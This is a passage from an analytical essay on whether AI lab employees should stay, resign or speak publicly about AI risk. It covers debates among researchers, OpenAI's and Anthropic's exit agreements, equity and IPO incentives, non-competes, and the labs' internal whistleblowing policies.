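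Carlsmith interpreted much the same history more kindly a year earlier. He thought Anthropic had made sacrifices to avoid pushing the frontier, which suggested that its reluctance was genuine even though it later gave way. He added that if the company had actually promised investors to hold back, breaking that promise would be a reason to trust its other commitments less. The two accounts are compatible, because people can sincerely intend to hold back and still decide, each time the choice comes up, that this is the wrong moment to do so.

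A company also has to use its lead for something. CA23 describes Anthropic's apparent strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research, and predicts that the lead will be less than a month. That prediction is one of the few claims in the debate that outsiders can partly check, by comparing what the companies release and when, although unreleased models complicate the comparison.

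The claim that rivals would behave worse is much harder to check. Staff at several labs can make it about one another, and they can't all be right. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do things differently. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern deep learning, rejects both this argument and the similar one about China. In an open letter to lab researchers in the publication Transformer, Bengio (2026) wrote that none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build AI safely.

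That may be true, but it doesn't quite answer the argument, because a careful company could still be better than a careless one even if both are unprepared. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. An employee who agreed with him could stay at Anthropic and, without contradiction, want somebody to stop the whole race.

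### Staying, but saying so

Buteau and Bagiński wanted such employees to say so publicly, but didn't insist that anyone resign. A worried researcher could work at a lab as "plan B" while saying openly that plan A was an international agreement not to build dangerous superintelligence. They compared this with nuclear arms control, where the United States did not disarm on its own but people made clear that they would support a mutual deal. On this view, staff who keep quiet make a deal harder, because people can't organise around a wish they don't know others share.

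The essay also asked people concerned about AI risk to be deeply suspicious of anyone who joined a lab without speaking out. One participant in the discussion that followed called this an attempted threat. Another warned that people would feel pressure to make extreme statements under such a norm. That pressure is a serious problem for the proposal, because a public statement is much less informative if the speaker would have lost friends by not making it.

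Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind declined to call publicly for a ban because he expected that doing so would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the lab. He thought a lab was unlikely to fire anyone over it, since that might create a martyr, but he worried that senior figures would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them. He was sure this had already happened to some extent after several waves of safety staff left OpenAI.

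His main opponent was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Soares thought policymakers were confused about whether the race and its dangers were real, partly because people at the labs never said the world would be better off without the race. He saw a huge difference between saying that AI carries a lot of risk and asking the world to shut down every lab, including one's own. A company can say AI is risky while asking for more money or arguing that it should be in charge. Soares said he had heard multiple elected officials respond to the lack of calls for such a shutdown.

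Nanda agreed that the statements were different but doubted that a few more researchers would matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and perhaps the best-known scientist in the field, was already giving strong warnings, and lab chiefs were not asking for their labs to be shut down. Nanda would have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to ask for a shutdown. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one lab would change what their colleagues felt able to say, and that this would eventually affect the company's leaders.

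Nanda and Soares disagreed less about methods. Nanda was more optimistic about a widely shared internal memo, or about posting frightening examples of AI behaviour in popular company channels. Soares agreed that for a low-profile researcher this was probably better than a public statement. He also objected to Nanda's account of press access, saying he would rather researchers resigned and explained why than gave interviews on condition that they never called for the AI race to stop. Nanda thought a cautious press policy was a poor reason to give up the rest of his work.

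A former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who had once agreed with Nanda sided with Soares. The researcher thought most people in an organisation decide what is too risky to say by watching everyone else rather than by acting on their own beliefs, so someone who works quietly for change may strengthen the taboo. The researcher remembered being afraid at OpenAI of making people angry enough to fire them, even when they didn't much mind whether they stayed. Some of the risk of speaking out may therefore be imaginary, although this is one person's recollection.

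The events of September 2026 favour Soares on part of the disagreement. Fortune (2026) listed public support from Marks and Evan Hubinger among the things that set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that public attention to AI risk had surged and that chief executives of frontier labs had called for a slowdown. At least some officials noticed the warning, since the Pentagon rejected it.

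But the timing may have mattered more than the speakers. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that similar warnings had little effect for years. It says that by September, an incident involving OpenAI's systems and the AI company Hugging Face, along with striking research results, had made the public much more receptive. If so, Nanda could have been right in 2025 about statements made that year.

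His guess of 50 is harder to assess. In July 2026 more than 1,100 frontier lab employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so a junior researcher could sign with little risk. Their request was also milder than the one Nanda and Soares were discussing. Nanda was most concerned that people who spoke out would lose influence. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this happened to Hubinger and Marks, because a manager can quietly stop consulting someone and leave very little evidence.

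### The case for leaving

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people who expect to influence a lab from inside are fooling themselves. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told them, "Wake up and quit." She accepted that quitting would mean giving up money, prestige and the hope that the company would fix the problem, for work that is less glamorous and has a less obvious path to success.

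Bengio makes a gentler case for leaving. He doesn't condemn people who stay, and he says they have real reasons to, above all their access to information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He concludes that people who truly prioritise safety should leave.

Some critics add that safety staff do harm just by working at a lab. A lab that employs respected safety researchers can point to them when it talks to regulators, customers and idealistic recruits. Critics call this safetywashing when the researchers' presence does more to reassure people than their work does to protect the public. Soares thought alignment researchers' implicit approval was a key reason the AI race could continue. He expected policymakers to take notice if those researchers all resigned and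 blamed the race.

Nanda doubted that mass resignations would damage the companies' case as much as Soares hoped. Many people at labs work on getting models to do what users want. Most of them aren't thinking much about extinction and wouldn't quit, and a company could easily present them to a policymaker as its alignment staff. If Nanda is right, a single researcher has little effect on a lab's credibility, whether they stay or leave.

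Carlsmith responded by publishing his disagreements with Anthropic before he started work there, so that people could see how far he was endorsing the company by joining it. That helps people who read them, but most people who learn that a well-known AI risk philosopher works at Anthropic will not read a long essay with 25 footnotes.

People who urge others to leave can deceive themselves too. Bengio admits to years of motivated reasoning in which he played down colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. He now has a different interest, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and in the same letter he tells lab researchers that it lacks time and "people like you". Neither Bengio's interest in LawZero nor Carlsmith's salary makes their arguments wrong.

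Elmore's claim that insiders will be corrupted is hard to test, because someone who joins a lab and becomes less worried may have been corrupted or may have learned something. Hubinger is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since after years of work on these problems he still says in public that AI could kill everyone. Elmore could reply that Hubinger is also still helping a company build it.

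Researchers can leave a lab and continue working on safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that tests or audits labs' models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. He hoped to change companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible, which a company can't show by checking itself.

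### Putting numbers on replacement

The fear that someone worse will take one's place is easier to assess as a sum. The net effect of staying is:

(employee's safety contribution − replacement's safety contribution) + inside influence − added acceleration − credibility lent

"Added acceleration" is how much more this employee speeds up the development of more capable AI than the replacement would. Influence and credibility also count only to the extent that they exceed the replacement's. The numbers in this table are invented and in arbitrary units.

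| Assumption | Employee | Replacement | Influence | Acceleration | Credibility | Net effect of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Replacement is just as good | 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Nobody listens to the employee | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Company gains more credibility | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

If the starting guess is right, staying does a little good, but a three-point change in any one of three assumptions would make it harmful. Nobody can measure these things nearly that precisely.

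The quality of the replacement is probably the easiest to investigate. Safety teams at frontier labs attract many more applicants than they can hire, which suggests that the next person may be almost as skilled. Defenders of staying reply that the main difference is how worried the person is. Someone who takes a job that a more worried person refused is likely to be less worried, and will talk differently to colleagues at lunch. If thousands of people refused or quit for the same reason, exit would weaken voice, as Hirschman feared.

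The calculation so far leaves out what the employee would do elsewhere. If an outside job would produce 4 points of benefit, after allowing for whoever else might have done it, the employee should leave even on the starting guess. People who favoured working inside labs used to argue that independent safety research had so little money that a researcher who turned down a lab might find no funding. That argument is weaker now. Bengio says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Carlsmith thought a better opportunity elsewhere was the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic, but he chose not to publish the details of that comparison, so readers can't assess it.

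People weighing the good and harm of working at a lab can easily bias the result without noticing. An employee might claim to be replaceable ("they would build it without me") and also irreplaceable ("nobody else here would push for safety as I do"). Both claims can be true of the same person, but anyone who applies the first to all the harm they might do and the second to all the good should distrust their conclusion. Critics of the labs can make the opposite mistake. Because a contribution to a more powerful model is much easier to see than an accident that didn't happen, they may demand that researchers give up a lot of safety work to avoid speeding up AI development slightly.

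### When leaving depends on others

This calculation treats everyone else's decisions as fixed. The capabilities researcher at Anthropic who called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless did not make that assumption. He believed his work probably did more good than harm because it gave Anthropic in particular more influence, though he counted speeding up AI as a harm. He was about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. He wrote that he would "probably quit for decision theory reasons" if he thought large fractions of staff at other labs felt as he did.

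The idea is that people who reason alike tend to reach the same conclusion. If thousands of researchers were reasoning the same way, his decision to quit would be a sign that many others were deciding to quit too, and together they could slow the race, which he couldn't do alone. He stayed because he didn't think meaningful numbers of people elsewhere reasoned like this. He feared he was playing against "defect-bot", a player in game theory that betrays its partner whatever the partner does.

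Six researchers at different labs might each be willing to resign only if at least three of the others do. If each expects the rest to stay, all six stay, even though all six would resign if they knew about one another. If two of them would never resign, the other four can still leave together, because each has three companions. But if one of those four also refuses, the other three have only two companions each, so they stay too.

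The Anthropic researcher's choice therefore depends on what he guesses strangers will do, while they have to make the same guess about him. Staff have occasionally tried to make such guesses unnecessary. In February 2026 Google and OpenAI employees published a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which they accused of trying to divide the companies. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026). They weren't proposing to quit, but researchers who wanted to could similarly sign a pledge to leave that took effect only when enough people at enough labs had joined. Some signatories might break the pledge, and labs outside it could carry on.

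Companies face a similar problem. Carlsmith considered whether Anthropic should stop on its own because it would want every lab to follow that policy. He decided that it didn't have to, because some competitors seemed determined to continue whatever anyone else did. Benton points out that companies that agreed to hold back would also currently risk antitrust liability.

The belief that others would never cooperate is convenient for someone with a well-paid job, but it may be true, and the Anthropic researcher did say what would change his mind. The belief is more worrying when it becomes fatalism. In a passage Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and that the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. If enough people reason this way, their expectation that the race will continue helps keep it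 going.

These disagreements are largely about facts that the labs keep private, so more debate won't settle much. A lab knows who took over a departed researcher's work, and may know whether an internal objection ever delayed a release. Even if labs shared this information, people would still disagree about whether it is right to help build something that might destroy humanity on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise do it worse. Carlsmith raised this objection himself. He answered that he had a reasonably strong intuition that at least some of the people he knew at AI companies were right to be there, but he didn't claim to have worked out the full moral calculation.

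## Contracts, equity and the cost of leaving

People who leave a lab normally give up the shares they haven't yet earned. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The terms are public because former employees gave the papers to Vox, which published them that month. OpenAI sent departing employees a letter and a release of claims (OpenAI, 2024). It had paid staff partly in units of a holding company rather than ordinary shares. Under the letter, anyone with vested units had to sign the release within 60 days to keep them. The release became void if the employee didn't sign it within seven days.

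A release of claims is a promise not to sue. Employers often ask for one and usually pay severance in return, but OpenAI offered only the units that the employee had already earned. The release also went well beyond lawsuits:

- The employee could not make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date.
- The employee could discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and was liable if any of them talked.
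- The employee could not interfere with OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers or investors. Someone who urged former colleagues to resign, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026, might have broken this promise.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.

The release mainly restricted what people could say in public. It didn't stop anyone from giving information to a government agency or taking part in an investigation, though employees waived any money they might win from OpenAI by doing so.

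OpenAI could make this demand because the agreements staff accepted when they received their equity required them to sign a release when they left. An employee could reasonably have expected this to mean giving up the right to sue, and learned only on leaving that it also meant agreeing not to criticize the company.

Some departing employees asked for more time. In emails that Vox saw, an OpenAI representative refused one person an extra week and warned another, who wanted two, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". A third former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that barred people who didn't sign from future tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company may sell some of their shares. These may be the only way to sell such shares for years, so someone excluded from them could be left with valuable shares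 they can't sell.

The holding company's documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. They also allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in spring 2024 without signing. He discussed the decision in an online thread started by simeon_c, who wanted funders to compensate him. Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up made up about 85% of his family's net worth, leaving them with the other 15%. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he wanted to be able to criticise the company later. He wasn't yet sure what he would say, or whether the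 sacrifice had been worth it.

Vox reported the exit terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

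Vox then published holding-company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI these powers over equity. Altman approved the documents by signing them, but he may not have read every clause, since chief executives do sign long documents prepared by lawyers. This explanation is less plausible for Kwon, who signed the exit letter as general counsel, because the letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. He did accept responsibility for the delay in catching it.

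On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, and said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. It excluded those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Senior people, who may have the most to tell, are more likely to negotiate such terms.

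The announcement didn't settle who could sell in tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. CNBC reported in June that the company had promised to treat current and former staff alike.

The May promise covered people who hadn't signed, so Kokotajlo may well have kept his units. He still took a risk, because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

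These papers show that OpenAI made the threat, and the emails show that its staff repeated it to people who hesitated. According to Vox, most former employees gave in and signed. We can't tell from this how many of them would otherwise have published criticism, since some presumably liked the company or had nothing to add. But the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing who had signed, so for several years nobody could safely treat a former OpenAI employee's silence as approval.

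Kokotajlo's readers also disagreed about ordinary confidentiality agreements. One had signed at least three with OpenAI, including one for a visit to give a talk, and thought them perfectly reasonable. Another had met many people who didn't know exactly what their agreements covered, so they said almost nothing about the company. A contract can keep people quiet in this way even if a court would never enforce it, especially when they can't easily afford to find out whether it would.

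### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic faced a milder version of the same criticism that summer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum for a secret promise never to disparage it. He knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never made vested equity depend on signing a non-disparagement agreement. It had, however, routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed them could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

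McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka told him that this looked like a lie, because the agreements Habryka knew of had plainly forbidden it. The best public evidence supports Habryka on the wording. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, published clauses from the agreement he signed when he left Anthropic in 2022, and they required both sides to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish clarified that he meant everyone was now free to talk about the agreements, and that he wasn't denying Anthropic had offered confidential ones.

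Nanda's account is otherwise fairly favorable to the company. He had worked there for six months and had no equity to lose. Anthropic gave him a cash payment for signing and paid for an independent lawyer to advise him and negotiate changes. The agreement, under British law, bound Anthropic as well as Nanda and allowed both to make protected disclosures or report crimes. When he asked for a release in 2024, Anthropic agreed. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered leaving without the money.

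After he was released from the clause, Nanda said he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and would have considered going back, though he worried that it was making the AI race worse. The clause had kept him from sharing a fairly mild opinion. But he is only one person, and someone with a worse story to tell might have been more reluctant to ask for a release or to publish afterwards.

People who refused to sign Anthropic's agreement lost only an extra payment, while those who refused OpenAI's had reason to fear losing most of their savings. In both cases, the public could not find out who had signed.

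### After the promises of 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from their standard exit paperwork. The promises did not rule out such clauses in individually negotiated settlements. OpenAI's release of former staff excluded people with mutual non-disparagement agreements, whereas Anthropic released Nanda from one. Ordinary confidentiality duties continued. An outsider would need copies of the paperwork that people leaving in 2026 sign to confirm that the companies kept these promises.

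The behaviour of recent leavers is some indirect evidence. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026, and within about a day he said on X that the frontier labs were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell shares if they could. Under the 2024 release, OpenAI could have called this disparagement and tried to take his equity. Coxon attacked both companies when he left Anthropic. Perhaps neither Ho nor Coxon had signed anything restrictive, or perhaps they had and took the risk.

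In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley's office said that severance and confidentiality agreements at some AI companies still discouraged staff from reporting to the government. Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had come to him. His office didn't name a company or publish a contract, so its statement is much weaker evidence than the papers Vox obtained. Whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements.

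### Moving to a rival

A researcher who thinks another lab is more careful may want to move there. A non-compete clause, which bars someone from working for a competitor for a period after leaving, can delay or prevent the move.

California voids almost all non-compete clauses. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code protects a person's right to practise a lawful profession, with exceptions mainly for people selling a business or their share of one. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court refused to allow even narrow non-competes for ordinary employees, and since 2024 the law has applied regardless of where the employee signed the contract. Companies can still protect trade secrets, so a researcher may join a rival but can't bring unpublished methods along.

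OpenAI's 2024 release referred to "non-competition" obligations even though it was governed by Californian law. No clause set out any such obligations, and two paragraphs were marked as intentionally blank, so the reference may have been left over from a template. The employee had only seven days to find a lawyer, who would probably have told them not to worry about it.

English law is more favourable to employers, and courts may enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and had kept paying them during that period. Six months was reportedly common for people working on its Gemini models. Google said that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively because the work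 was sensitive.

Google has a good argument that researchers who leave will still remember training methods that could give a rival an advantage. Paying them while they wait is also much fairer than leaving them without an income. But AI changes a lot in a year, and someone who expects to return with outdated knowledge may decide not to leave.

Employers can also use a long notice period for the same purpose, paying the person to stay at home until it ends, which British employers call garden leave. People on garden leave are still employees and owe their employer loyalty, so publicly attacking the company could cost them the remaining pay. A non-compete that begins after employment ends doesn't in itself forbid criticism, and it usually wouldn't stop someone from joining a university, a regulator or a campaign group. It makes moving to a rival lab harder but does little to prevent a public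 resignation.

### Visas and later jobs

Staff on work visas have less time to look for another job. A worker on the common H-1B visa who loses or leaves a job in the US generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An application for permanent residence can also depend on the employer, and someone who resigns early in the process may have to start again.

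The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in August 2026, is official evidence that the company sponsored staff for permanent residence. It concerned the job advertisements that employers place as part of such applications. The department found reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had discriminated against US workers by making them apply by post, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI and another company, Statsig, agreed to pay $1.2 million and to set aside $2 million for possible back pay. The settlement doesn't show that any sponsored employee kept quiet out of fear for their status. That fear would be reasonable, but an employee who felt it would have reason not to say so publicly.

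Evidence about later jobs is thinner and mixed. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's refusal argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major lab should be ruled out of leadership positions in AI safety, particularly in policy. If employers agreed, signing could make it harder to find work, just as refusing could. Some people who leave find work quickly. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, and Ho started a company that sells training data to frontier labs, presumably including the one he had just called overvalued. But people who tried to leave and couldn't find a job are less likely to publish an essay about it, and rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason.

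### How equity rewards staying

Even if nobody threatens an employee, unvested equity is a reason to stay.

Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested, and he left after four. Two more months would have taken him to early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He pointed out that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which could in principle benefit from an attack on Anthropic, but he had attacked OpenAI as well.

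Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI, amid fierce competition for talent, had ended a six-month wait before new hires' equity began to vest. The change makes it less expensive for a new employee to leave over an early disagreement.

Share-sale restrictions can keep a person's wealth in the company after they leave. Ho told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares he couldn't sell until the company had gone public and a lock-up had ended. A lock-up is a waiting period that stops insiders from selling large numbers of shares at once. The shares made up a huge proportion of his net worth, yet he warned that their price could plausibly fall by half. His complaint was about business rather than safety, but it shows that a person can have a large financial interest in a lab and still criticise it.

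In an example with invented figures, two engineers at a private lab each have 24,000 vested shares and earn 1,000 more a month. One resigns now. The other stays for another year, during which the company goes public and the lock-up ends. Neither sells any shares before then.

| Invented case | Leaves before the offering | Leaves after the lock-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | 24,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |
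| Value if the price is $80 | $1.92 million | $2.88 million | $0.96 million |
| Value if the price is $40 | $0.96 million | $1.44 million | $0.48 million |
| Value at $80 if the company cancels the early leaver's vested shares | $0 | $2.88 million | $2.88 million |

The early leaver gives up nearly a million dollars at the higher price, as well as a year's salary. Most people would find that hard to ignore, but it is payment for another year's work. The early leaver keeps the shares already earned and benefits if the offering raises their value. Cancelling vested shares triples the cost of leaving early, because the company would also be taking two years of past pay. (Real contracts can be less generous than the invented one. Some private companies require both a period of work and a sale or public offering before shares fully vest, and what happens to people who leave in between depends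 on the small print.)

Both engineers also have a reason to protect the share price. If a public warning reduced an $80 price by 5%, the engineer with 24,000 shares would lose $96,000. A single statement is unlikely to move a huge company's price that much, so this probably matters less than the shares an employee would lose by resigning or being fired. Owning part of the company may also lead people to convince themselves that it is doing well, a bias that wouldn't show up in any contract.

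### The Anthropic and OpenAI offerings

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and trading opened at $111.50, but two days later the price had fallen to $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). With about 13.4 billion shares outstanding, the offering price valued the company at roughly $1.1 trillion, far below the nearly $2 trillion Nolan had mentioned in September. The prices don't show how much of the difference, if any, came from Coxon's warning rather than from investors' doubts about profits or a general fall in technology shares.

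Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages about $44 million each, but early employees may own vastly more than recent hires.

Current and former employees, along with consultants, officers and directors other than the founders, could sell a combined total of up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. Former employees could sell alongside people who had stayed, the opposite of what OpenAI had threatened in 2024. Most insiders' shares remained locked up, with about 303 million due for release on 15 December, the same number on 5 January, and larger releases later.

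OpenAI remains private, though it announced in June 2026 that it had filed paperwork for an offering (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November its president, Greg Brockman, said only that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Staff who want to resign and cash out their shares may therefore have to rely on tender offers for some time.

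### People who can afford to speak

Waiting for an offering is risky. Pau noted in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker, had fallen sharply in the six months after its offering, which hurt employees who had held on to them. Someone who stays at a lab for the money could do another year of work they think is dangerous and end up with less than they expected.

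Money can also make employees freer to speak, because someone who has sold enough shares to live on can criticise the company without worrying much about dismissal. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Some of them may say why. Others will be tired, or want to start companies, or never have worried about AI risk.

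The people who have spoken out so far had different amounts of money at stake. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth, while Coxon left with no Anthropic shares. Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while they still worked for the company, about ten weeks before the offering, when a dispute with it could have been especially expensive. Their holdings aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much they were risking.

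If money is keeping many Anthropic employees quiet, more of them are likely to speak up as the lock-up releases let them sell their shares. An increase would suggest that money had kept them quiet, though a new scandal or a frightening new model could also cause one. If there is no increase, unvested shares may still be holding some people back, but it would be harder to argue that money is the main reason for their silence.

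## How companies let staff report concerns internally

Less than three weeks after Vox reported OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI lab employees published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did, including all six who signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

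The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections missed many of the risks they had in mind, because nobody yet regulated those risks. They asked the companies to make four commitments instead:

- The company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with pay that someone had already earned.
- It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
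- It would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also go to the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI (2026) later said it had opened the hotline in April 2024. Hotline reports went to OpenAI's own staff, not to a regulator or an independent organisation. In October 2024, OpenAI published a three-page reporting policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy because reports went through the legal team, who would also have to defend the company.

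### A safety concern at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced that policy with a much longer one (OpenAI, 2026). Suppose a tester hears that another team is about to release a model without a test required by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for measuring and limiting the most severe risks. OpenAI would like the tester to raise this during normal work, perhaps at a launch meeting. If that doesn't resolve the concern, or the tester feels uncomfortable doing it, they can go to the Compliance team or use the hotline it manages, now called the Integrity Line.

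Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, and Compliance can send questions back without learning who is answering. OpenAI says it can't access metadata that would identify the person. Staff have to take the company's word for this, although the 2024 letter asked for anonymity they could verify. The report itself may also identify the tester if only five people knew about the missing test.

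OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. If the team deliberately broke the rules, the report concerns misconduct, and OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. OpenAI then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns a team to gather documents and interview people, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee.

If the team overlooked the test, the report is more likely to count as an "AI Safety Concern". Compliance then consults experts on the subject to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the reporter when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for finishing it and doesn't require the team to delay the release in the meantime.

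The difference has a sensible reason. Whether a model is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule researchers on it. Still, an employee who reports a colleague for fraud gets a firmer procedure than one who reports that a model may be dangerous.

Compliance can close a safety concern if it finds that suitable people have considered the matter. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the advisory group assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes recommendations to executives, who can decide without it. The committee can demand reports from executives and reverse their decisions.

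A worried employee would therefore want the concern to reach the board committee, but the policy gives them no direct way to send it there. It also provides no appeal, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports lab insiders, pointed out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

OpenAI lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. Its examples are Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the National Labor Relations Board and California's Attorney General. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't among them. In an appendix for the European Union, OpenAI acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as imminent danger. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets except in a protected disclosure, so the company has not accepted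 the letter's fourth request.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. Any employer would want that exception, since otherwise people could protect themselves from a bad review by filing a report. But a vindictive manager could use it to disguise retaliation. AIWI says a company's promise doesn't necessarily give staff a right they can enforce in court.

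### A breach of Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's best-documented procedure covers only breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, staff can report a possible breach by name or anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who doesn't report to that officer.

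The officer also approves decisions to develop or release models and interprets the policy in doubtful cases, so someone who thinks a release broke the rules may well be complaining about the officer's own decision. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate, so directors could notice if management was rejecting everything. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation. The policy doesn't specify whether or when someone who files a report will hear back. Its governance section names no outside authority that staff can approach, although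 they have legal rights to do so.

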